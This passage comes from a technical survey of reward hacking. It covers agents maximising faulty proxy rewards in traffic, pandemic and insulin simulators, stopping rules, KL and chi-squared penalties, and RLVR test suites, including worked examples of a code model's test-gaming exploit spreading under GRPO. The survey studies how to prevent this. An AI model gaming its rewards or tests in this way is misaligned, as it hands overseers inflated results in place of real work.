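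| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the highway task with average speed as the proxy, small networks merged their car into traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the waiting car stays on the ramp and the rest drive at 30, the average is 28.5, but its passengers never arrive.

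The change in the pandemic task was less obviously bad. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This treatment cost more overall, at 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin. This is a failure only for a patient who cares more about cost than about risk.

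Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways too. When the highway agent could control acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so the proxy did not reveal the drop. More accurate infection data had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. In Riverraid, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no such drop.

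The proxies were not obviously poor. In 30 trial runs per agent, proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even after training had lowered the true reward. Among the tasks they tested for this, only the highway proxy based on average speed had a negative correlation. A designer who checks that the two rise and fall together in an early agent's behaviour has therefore not shown that the proxy is safe to maximise. (Later researchers based a definition of reward hacking on correlated proxies.)

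Abrupt changes are especially problematic because results from smaller agents do not predict them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On at least one of five tests, each detector had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one (guessing would give 50%). The researchers introduced the reward faults on purpose, so the five failures out of nine do not show how often ordinary rewards fail.

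### Why the true reward turns

In the geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward can start to fall when steepest ascent on the proxy reaches a face of the solid of possible policies. To see why in two dimensions, suppose the proxy rises fastest in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the true reward in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, about 74 degrees away. The optimiser starts at $(0, 0)$ and cannot go beyond $x = 1$ or $y = 2$.

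| Position | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the wall, (1, 0.75) | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Corner, (1, 2) | 2.00 | −0.40 |

Increasing $x$ raises both the proxy and the true reward. The optimiser follows the proxy's gradient until it reaches a boundary where it can no longer increase $x$. It can still raise the proxy by increasing $y$, but this lowers the true reward.

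In higher dimensions, the path may meet many faces. The true reward can keep rising after a turn, but each turn leaves the path less aligned with the proxy, so the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance and the risk that the true reward will fall increases. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this path, although a policy gradient takes its steps in a network's parameters, where distances are different.

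The geometry also allows the best policy to change suddenly. A linear reward usually has its maximum at a corner of the solid. As the proxy's arrow turns slowly away from the true reward, the best policy for the proxy stays at one corner and then jumps to another. Karwowski and colleagues show this in an environment with two states and two actions. Pan and colleagues saw similar jumps, but they changed the size of the network and kept the proxy fixed, so the geometry is at most part of the explanation for their results.

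### A stopping rule and its price

If the designer can put a limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, the same picture shows when to stop. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the optimiser's next step and the proxy's arrow. The least favourable true reward is a further $\theta$ away, on the other side. It falls if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The optimiser should therefore stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

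$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta\, \lVert R_1 \rVert ,$$

where $J_1$ is the proxy's return and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of its arrow, counting only directions in which policies can move. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour.

In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.96. The proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 0.6 along it. Because 0.6 is below 0.96, the rule stops the optimiser at the wall, where the true reward is highest. Karwowski and colleagues proved that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy decreases before the optimiser reaches the stopping point. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does in steepest ascent, the rule also stops at the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true reward.

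Because the rule is cautious, it can stop even when the true reward would have kept rising. Suppose the designer allows for an angle of 74 degrees, but the true reward is $(0.6, 0.8)$, only 16 degrees from the proxy. Stopping at the wall gives a true reward of 1.2, while continuing to the corner would have given 2.2. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

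Choosing the angle $\theta$ is the main difficulty. The optimiser stops too soon if $\theta$ is too large, but if it is too small, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Designers can estimate $\theta$ if they have a slow but reliable way to measure the true reward, such as expert judgement. Visit counts are also hard to estimate in large environments. The rule is therefore most useful where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

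### One peak or several

Stopping early would be easier if the true reward always had a single peak, because a designer could measure it occasionally and stop at the first clear fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for methods that use a proxy to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. As selection becomes stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. These methods often use learned reward models, but the argument is about scores in general, so it is also relevant to hand-written proxies.

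With some proxies, true quality falls as optimisation increases and then recovers. Suppose the true quality of a model's outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores each output by its true quality, except that a bug adds 100 points to one output in a thousand, at random. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 outputs gives an average quality of 0.96, because usually none of them has the bonus. With 2,000 outputs, the winner usually has the bonus, and average quality drops to 0.70. With 10,000 outputs, about ten have the bonus, the best of those wins, and average quality recovers to 0.90. A designer who stopped when quality first fell would do well, but one who saw only the recovery might wrongly conclude that the proxy was sound.

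An error that affects every output equally does no harm, as Wahi notes, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Under strong selection, the result depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very good solutions. If true quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2 and outputs that score 10 an average of 5, so selection keeps helping. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality, further optimisation first becomes useless, because the top scores contain almost no information about quality, and may then become harmful.

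Earlier work assumed that a proxy's error was independent of true quality, which is doubtful for most hand-written proxies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that dependence does not change the outcome when extreme values of both quality and error are very rare. It also gives an example in which extreme errors are common and optimisation lowers true quality. A small average error on ordinary outputs reveals little about how often very large errors occur, so it is weak evidence that a proxy will remain reliable under strong optimisation.

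## Penalties for moving away from a trusted starting point, 2015 to 2026

Designers rarely know the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so they rarely know when to stop optimising. But they often have a starting point that behaves acceptably, such as an existing controller, a model of how people drive or a language model trained on human text. They can use this as the reference policy and penalise the optimiser for moving away from it, because the proxy is most likely to be sound for the kind of behaviour they had in mind when writing it.

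### Small steps can still go a long way

The usual measure of distance between policies is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical. If $\pi$ always gives an answer that $\pi_0$ gives 1% of the time, it is $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used it to limit each update. They wanted to solve a problem of estimation, not of gaming. A policy gradient method collects data with the current policy, so its predictions become unreliable if an update changes which states the policy visits. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, and $L(\pi)$ an estimate that assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old one. They proved that

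$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D^{\max},$$

where $D^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any single action can differ in value from the old policy's average. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor in front of $D^{\max}$ is 39,600, so an optimiser that obeyed the bound would take tiny steps. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead maximises $L$ while keeping the average KL divergence of each update below a fixed limit, called a trust region. PPO replaces this limit with a penalty or with clipping, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains.

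The return $\eta$ in this guarantee is measured under the written reward, so a trust region makes it more certain that the proxy will rise but does nothing to keep the true reward from falling. It also doesn't limit the total distance moved, only the size of each step. In the earlier example with two quantities on a circle, a limit of 0.1 radians per step would let the optimiser go from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ in 16 steps.

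### Two quantities and a penalty

Suppose the designer instead penalises the total distance from the start, by subtracting $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from $(0, 1)$. The proxy was $a$, the true objective is $a + b$, and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so the penalised proxy is

$$a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[a^2 + (b-1)^2\right] = a + \lambda b - \lambda .$$

The penalty gives the forgotten quantity $b$ a weight of $\lambda$. The optimum is at $a = 1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ and $b = \lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$.

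| Penalty weight, λ | Proxy, $a$ | $b$ | True value, $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty happens to restore exactly what the proxy left out. But the designer can't tell this from the proxy's values, which keep rising as $\lambda$ falls. To find the right weight, the designer has to measure the true objective at least a few times. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for language models. They sample several answers to each of a small set of questions, score them with the true reward, and use gradient ascent to adjust the weights given to the proxy and the reference model.

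The penalty also needs a suitable starting point. If the optimiser starts at $(-1, 0)$ and is penalised for distance from there, the penalised proxy is $(1-\lambda)a - \lambda$. This is highest at $(1, 0)$ if $\lambda$ is below 1 and at the start if $\lambda$ is above 1. No weight makes the true optimum the best point, because $b$ is zero at this start and the penalty has none to preserve.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

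For language models, the usual penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, trace it back to work from 2017 that called it "conservative fine-tuning". They point out that without the penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring output, over and over. This happens even if the reward is perfect, so the penalty also has a purpose unrelated to gaming, which is to keep a model's answers fluent and varied.

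We can find the best policy by writing both terms as one sum, a derivation that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out line by line:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

The first term, $\beta \log Z$, does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, which researchers call the tilted policy. Wang and colleagues note that information theorists knew this form by the 1960s and 1970s. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from a learned model or from a hand-written check of correctness,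 as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states.

The tilted policy shows how much protection a given $\beta$ offers. Suppose all ordinary outputs get the same reward, and an exploit that the reference policy produces with a small probability $q$ gets $B$ points more. Tilting multiplies the odds of the exploit by $e^{B/\beta}$, so the exploit takes over once $B$ exceeds about $\beta \log(1/q)$. With $B = 1$ and $q$ one in a million, the best policy uses the exploit 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. A designer who halves the penalty to get a little more reward could cross this threshold without warning. (Training might never find the exploit, but the penalty deserves no credit for that.)

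### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

The best-known measurements come from learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true objective. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as proxies. As a language model moved away from its starting point, its true score $R$ rose and then fell, following

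$$R = d\,(c_1 - c_2 \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)} ,$$

with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depended on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues then varied the weight of the KL penalty. The true score depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty made the model settle closer to its starting point. At any distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect was much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

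This result is relevant to hand-written objectives because the circle behaves the same way. Stopping the unpenalised optimiser after it has moved through an angle $t$ gives exactly the optimum for $\lambda = 1/\tan t$, so the penalty and early stopping give the designer the same set of solutions. A penalty can do better than early stopping only if it changes the direction of the path as well as how far the optimiser moves along it.

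Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how far the optimiser should move from the reference policy in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They too study learned rewards, but half of their theory holds for any proxy. If the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference policy, a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the average true reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At $K = 2$ that is two standard deviations, even with a perfect proxy. The same argument with the signs reversed limits the loss to the same amount, so a tight limit on the KL divergence prevents both large gains and large losses.

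The other half of their theory concerns proxies learned from human comparisons. With $M$ comparisons, a budget much larger than $\log M$ brings no further benefit, so squaring the number of comparisons only doubles the useful budget. The designer of a hand-written formula cannot set the budget this way, because the formula is not learned from comparisons.

### Errors with heavy tails

The limit on losses assumes a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the case where very large errors are more common. They split the proxy into the true value $V$ and an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kx}$ with $k > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise. They proved that with a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the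 reference policy stays arbitrarily small.

The proof constructs such a policy. It copies the reference policy, except that it produces outputs with errors above some large threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. Each of these adds more than $t$ to the score, so together they raise the average by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X > t)} .$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the expression shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. The table shows this for $c = 10$ by comparing a heavy tail with an exponential one.

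| Threshold, $t$ | Probability of a huge error in the new policy | KL divergence if $P(X>t) = t^{-3}$ | KL divergence if $P(X>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets its ten points for almost no penalty by exploiting the proxy more rarely but more extremely. The other 99.9% of its outputs are like those of the reference policy, so if the true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes. No choice of $\beta$ helps, because $Z$ in the formula for the tilted policy is infinite. Fixing the KL divergence at a target value doesn't help either. Kwa and colleagues argue that the optimiser would then make its exploits more extreme and improve its ordinary answers less.

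If the error $X$ and the true value $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. Where the tilted policy exists, this happens because $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the tilt towards high $V$ is as strong as it would be without any error.

This can fail when the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an example in which quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The proxy has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs of ordinary quality (between −1 and 1) and no errors for the rest. Nearly all the highest scores then go to ordinary outputs with large positive errors, and stricter selection never raises the average quality above 1.

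The scores from the two learned reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. Hand-written rewards may be at greater risk when a simulator computes them. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post about the same results, notes that agents exploiting a physics simulator often reach values thousands of times larger than normal. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. A reader of the post objected that an agent would have to encounter such rewards during training to learn from them, and that anyone checking for outliers would notice them.

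The post suggests two fixes. The first is to bound the reward. If it always lies between 0 and 1, an output that appears 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average. This works badly when the real stakes are also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. The second fix is to cap how much likelier any action may become than it was under the reference policy. With a cap of 100, an exploit that the reference policy uses once in a million times can't appear more than once in ten thousand.

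### Proxies that work under normal behaviour

Neither fix says how far the optimiser can safely go. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived an answer from the way designers choose proxies. A designer usually imagines typical behaviour and writes a formula that works for it. In normal traffic, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. (The circle narrowly escapes this definition, because the true value ends at 1, exactly where it began.)

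Let $\mu(s,a)$ be a policy's occupancy, which is its visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. The distance from the reference policy's occupancy $\mu_0$ is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\bigl(\mu(s,a) - \mu_0(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} .$$

Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference policy in proxy and true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The standardised proxy equals $r$ times the standardised true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the remainder can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Hence $G_{\text{proxy}} \le r\,G_{\text{true}} + \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, or

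$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

An improvement is certain if $G_{\text{proxy}}/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If we write the correlation $r$ as $\cos\theta$, this threshold is $\sin\theta$, as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. The comparison here covers the whole move instead of a single step, and it uses a different measure of distance. The requirement is demanding even at a correlation of 0.9, where the proxy has to gain more than about 0.44 standard deviations per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

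The bound suggests maximising the proxy's return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. Computing the occupancies exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and estimate $\mu/\mu_0$ from its output.

### Counting states instead of actions

The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. For a model that gives a single answer, this is equivalent to comparing occupancies. Over many steps, small changes in these probabilities can add up. Suppose the reference policy moves left or right with equal probability, and a new policy moves left 60% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.02, but after 100 steps the new policy is on average 20 places to the left, two standard deviations from the reference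 policy's average position.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They proved that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a limit on how much true reward a policy loses.

They also prefer $\chi^2$ to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. If a policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends a millionth of its time, that state adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but about 100 to $\chi^2$. Penalising $\chi^2$ also works for many heavy-tailed errors. By the same inequality as before, the average error can't rise by more than its standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so limiting $\chi^2$ limits the rise whenever that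 standard deviation is finite. An occupancy penalty that still uses KL divergence doesn't provide this protection, as the forum post on heavy tails notes.

Four of their tests had hand-written proxies. Three used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators of Pan and colleagues, though the insulin test now used cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. In the fourth, a robot had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a spot where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

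| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

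All the penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. For insulin, nearly all of the further improvement came from counting states as well as actions, while for the tomatoes, using $\chi^2$ made the larger difference. In the pandemic task, even the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did, because staying close to a mediocre reference policy ruled out most of the better policies.

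Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a designer could not normally do. Their results therefore show what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen weight. But they found that the $\chi^2$ and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which would make a poor choice less harmful.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked which policy does best if the true reward is the least favourable one with the assumed correlation. They fix the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, which doesn't affect the answer, and solve

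$$\max_\pi \; \min_{R} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R],$$

where $R$ ranges over all reward functions with correlation $r$ to the proxy. The inner problem has an exact solution. The worst reward gives the policy the least credit wherever its visits have increased by more than the proxy explains. Substituting it leads to the guarantee

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2} .$$

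This bound is tighter than the earlier one because it subtracts the part of the movement that the proxy accounts for. With $r = 0.6$, $G_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 5$, the earlier bound allows a loss of 1.31 standard deviations, and this one allows a loss of 1.00. However, both bounds become positive under the same condition, $G_{\text{proxy}} > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the new bound doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies.

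Both bounds require the policy to avoid states that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't cover rewards there. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method did visit such states, because the second network had too little training to recognise them. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. But accurate estimates need a lot of data. In their theory, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take 16 times as many samples.

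They tested their method on the same five environments as Laidlaw and colleagues, with five runs each. It had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and was competitive with it on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are less impressive because the method optimises for them. They also excluded from the worst-case calculation any run of behaviour that reached states the reference policy never visits, where gaming is most likely, and reported separately how often this happened.

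In a more informative test, on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations and scored the finished policies on all of them. The new method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, including ones not used in training.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The designer can see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects. When the true reward also included features outside this set, the variant lost much of its advantage, while the general method's performance barely dropped.

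The correlation $r$ is as hard to choose as $\lambda$ was on the circle. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method doesn't use the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$, and too high a value would make the guarantee false.

### The cost of penalising every departure

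A penalty on distance discourages improvements as well as exploits. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image-generating models. One proxy was a rule-based score for whether a program could read the requested text in the image. Without enough restraint, a model trained on this score produced legible words in noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds. A KL penalty can prevent this, but it slows learning and keeps the model near a reference model that is not very good. If two images have the same proxy score and the reference model is a thousand times less likely to produce one of them, the tilted policy is also a thousand times less likely to produce it, even if it is the better image.

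He and colleagues therefore penalise only suspicious images. They compare how an image ranks within its batch on the proxy with how it ranks on two other, learned reward models, and apply the KL penalty where the proxy's ranking is much higher. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent gaming in their experiments. (Other researchers have replaced the KL penalty altogether, with a penalty on steepness.)

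They also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty does not hold back later progress. This removes the limit on how far the model can move in total. On the circle with $\lambda = 4$, a fixed reference stops the optimiser at 14 degrees. If the designer moves the reference to each new optimum, the optimiser passes the true optimum at 45 degrees on the fourth move and continues towards $(1, 0)$. With a moving reference, only the other reward models can protect against slow drift, and only if they don't share the proxy's faults.

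## Rule-based rewards and test suites for language models, 2024 to 2026

A penalty limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward. Developers of language models have also tried to make the reward itself less faulty by replacing learned reward models with checks that people write. A short program can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on a list of tests. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training from rewards, notes that researchers call such rewards rule-based or verifiable. Training with them is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

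### Written checks in place of learned judges

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with both written checks and learned rewards, but preferred written checks wherever a question allowed them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called these checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a model trained on reasoning problems with no learned reward. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for this model because it had seen models game them during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process.

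The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward checked a final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, or ran the model's program on prepared tests. The format reward checked that the model put its reasoning between two markers, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

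The formula still left out readability and language consistency, and R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, although this slightly lowered performance. It also brought back learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on these preference-based rewards could lead the model to game them.

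*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, reports that some teams dropped the format reward and used only the accuracy reward. Models can learn the format quickly from a good prompt, and they may game a format reward. If each reward is worth one point, a model gets half the maximum for putting any wrong answer between the right markers.

### Why teams dropped the KL penalty

DeepSeek trained its models with GRPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that compares answers to the same question. It sampled 16 answers per question and gave answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

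$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})} .$$

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy gradient. DeepSeek also subtracted a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. By the threshold for KL-penalised policies, $\beta \log(1/q)$, an exploit that the reference policy produces once in a million answers will dominate if it adds more than about 0.014 points to the reward. This ignores the rescaling of rewards, which weakens the penalty further when rewards vary little. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not limit how far the model could move in total over 10,400 steps.

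Several teams then entirely dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty mattered more with a learned reward model, which is reliable only on outputs like those it was trained on, so moving far was risky. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text. The penalty also requires a second model to score every answer, and it discourages the long reasoning that the training is supposed to produce.

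This argument works well for mathematics with a single known answer, but less well for code. A test suite can accept a wrong program that its author did not anticipate, and a model that has moved far from its starting point may write one. The penalty also helped in the earlier experiment on short answers, where GRPO without it sometimes produced meaningless symbols.

### How an exploit spreads

Suppose an exploit passes the tests every time, honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and the model uses the exploit in 1% of its samples. A natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters, multiplies the probability of each strategy by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its average reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If $p$ is the exploit's share of samples, one step changes its odds to

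$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\eta(1 - 0.3)} .$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the odds of sampling the exploit grow by about 7% at each step (a factor of $e^{0.07}$). They start at 1 to 99, so the exploit reaches half of all samples after $\log(99)/0.07$, or about 66, steps.

| Step | Samples using the exploit | Samples passing the tests | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 20 | 4% | 33% | 29% |
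| 40 | 14% | 40% | 26% |
| 66 | 51% | 65% | 15% |
| 100 | 92% | 94% | 2% |

The pass rate rises slowly for the first 20 steps, as it might in ordinary training. By step 100 it is high, although the model has almost stopped solving problems. If the success rate of honest attempts rose to 60%, the odds of gaming the tests would grow more slowly, and gaming would need about 115 steps to take over. Gaming would also begin to spread about 50 times more slowly under an ordinary policy gradient with a separate score for each strategy, because each update only slightly changes the probability of a rare output.

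If the model never samples the exploit, training never reinforces it. Suppose the exploit starts at one in a million samples. According to the formula, with exact gradients it would reach half of all samples in about 197 steps. But at 512 answers per step, as DeepSeek used, those steps contain only about 100,000 answers, and the exploit has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. Over DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run of 5.3 million answers, it would almost certainly appear. Longer training therefore makes a rare exploit more likely to be sampled and reinforced, even if its starting probability is the same.

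GRPO also reinforces exploits most strongly on problems the model cannot solve. If one of 16 answers passes, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If 15 pass, each gets only about 0.26. A correct solution to a hard problem gets the same large advantage, but some problems have faulty tests that no correct program can pass, so only an exploit can pass them.

### Accidental passes and deliberate shortcuts

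*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of having too few tests in a suite. One group of small models trained on about three tests per programming task, and another trained on about 105 different tests per task. Everything else was the same, with 400 steps of GRPO, no KL penalty and five runs per group. Zhang then used the larger suite to score both groups on tasks they had not trained on.

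For the main 1.5-billion-parameter model, the small suite inflated the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart on the new tasks. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed real bugs in about 48% of them. The model already wrote such programs before training, and their share of samples did not grow.

The exploit in the 66-step example spreads because it works on every task and gets more reward than honest attempts, which mostly fail. Zhang's wrong programs looked like honest mistakes. Each one passes only its own task's tests, and a correct program for that task gets the same reward, which is probably why the wrong programs did not spread. Larger models and longer training might give different results. Zhang also found that a check that takes little compute could predict, before training, where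 such passes would occur. The check samples 16 programs per task and counts those that pass the small test suite but fail the large one.

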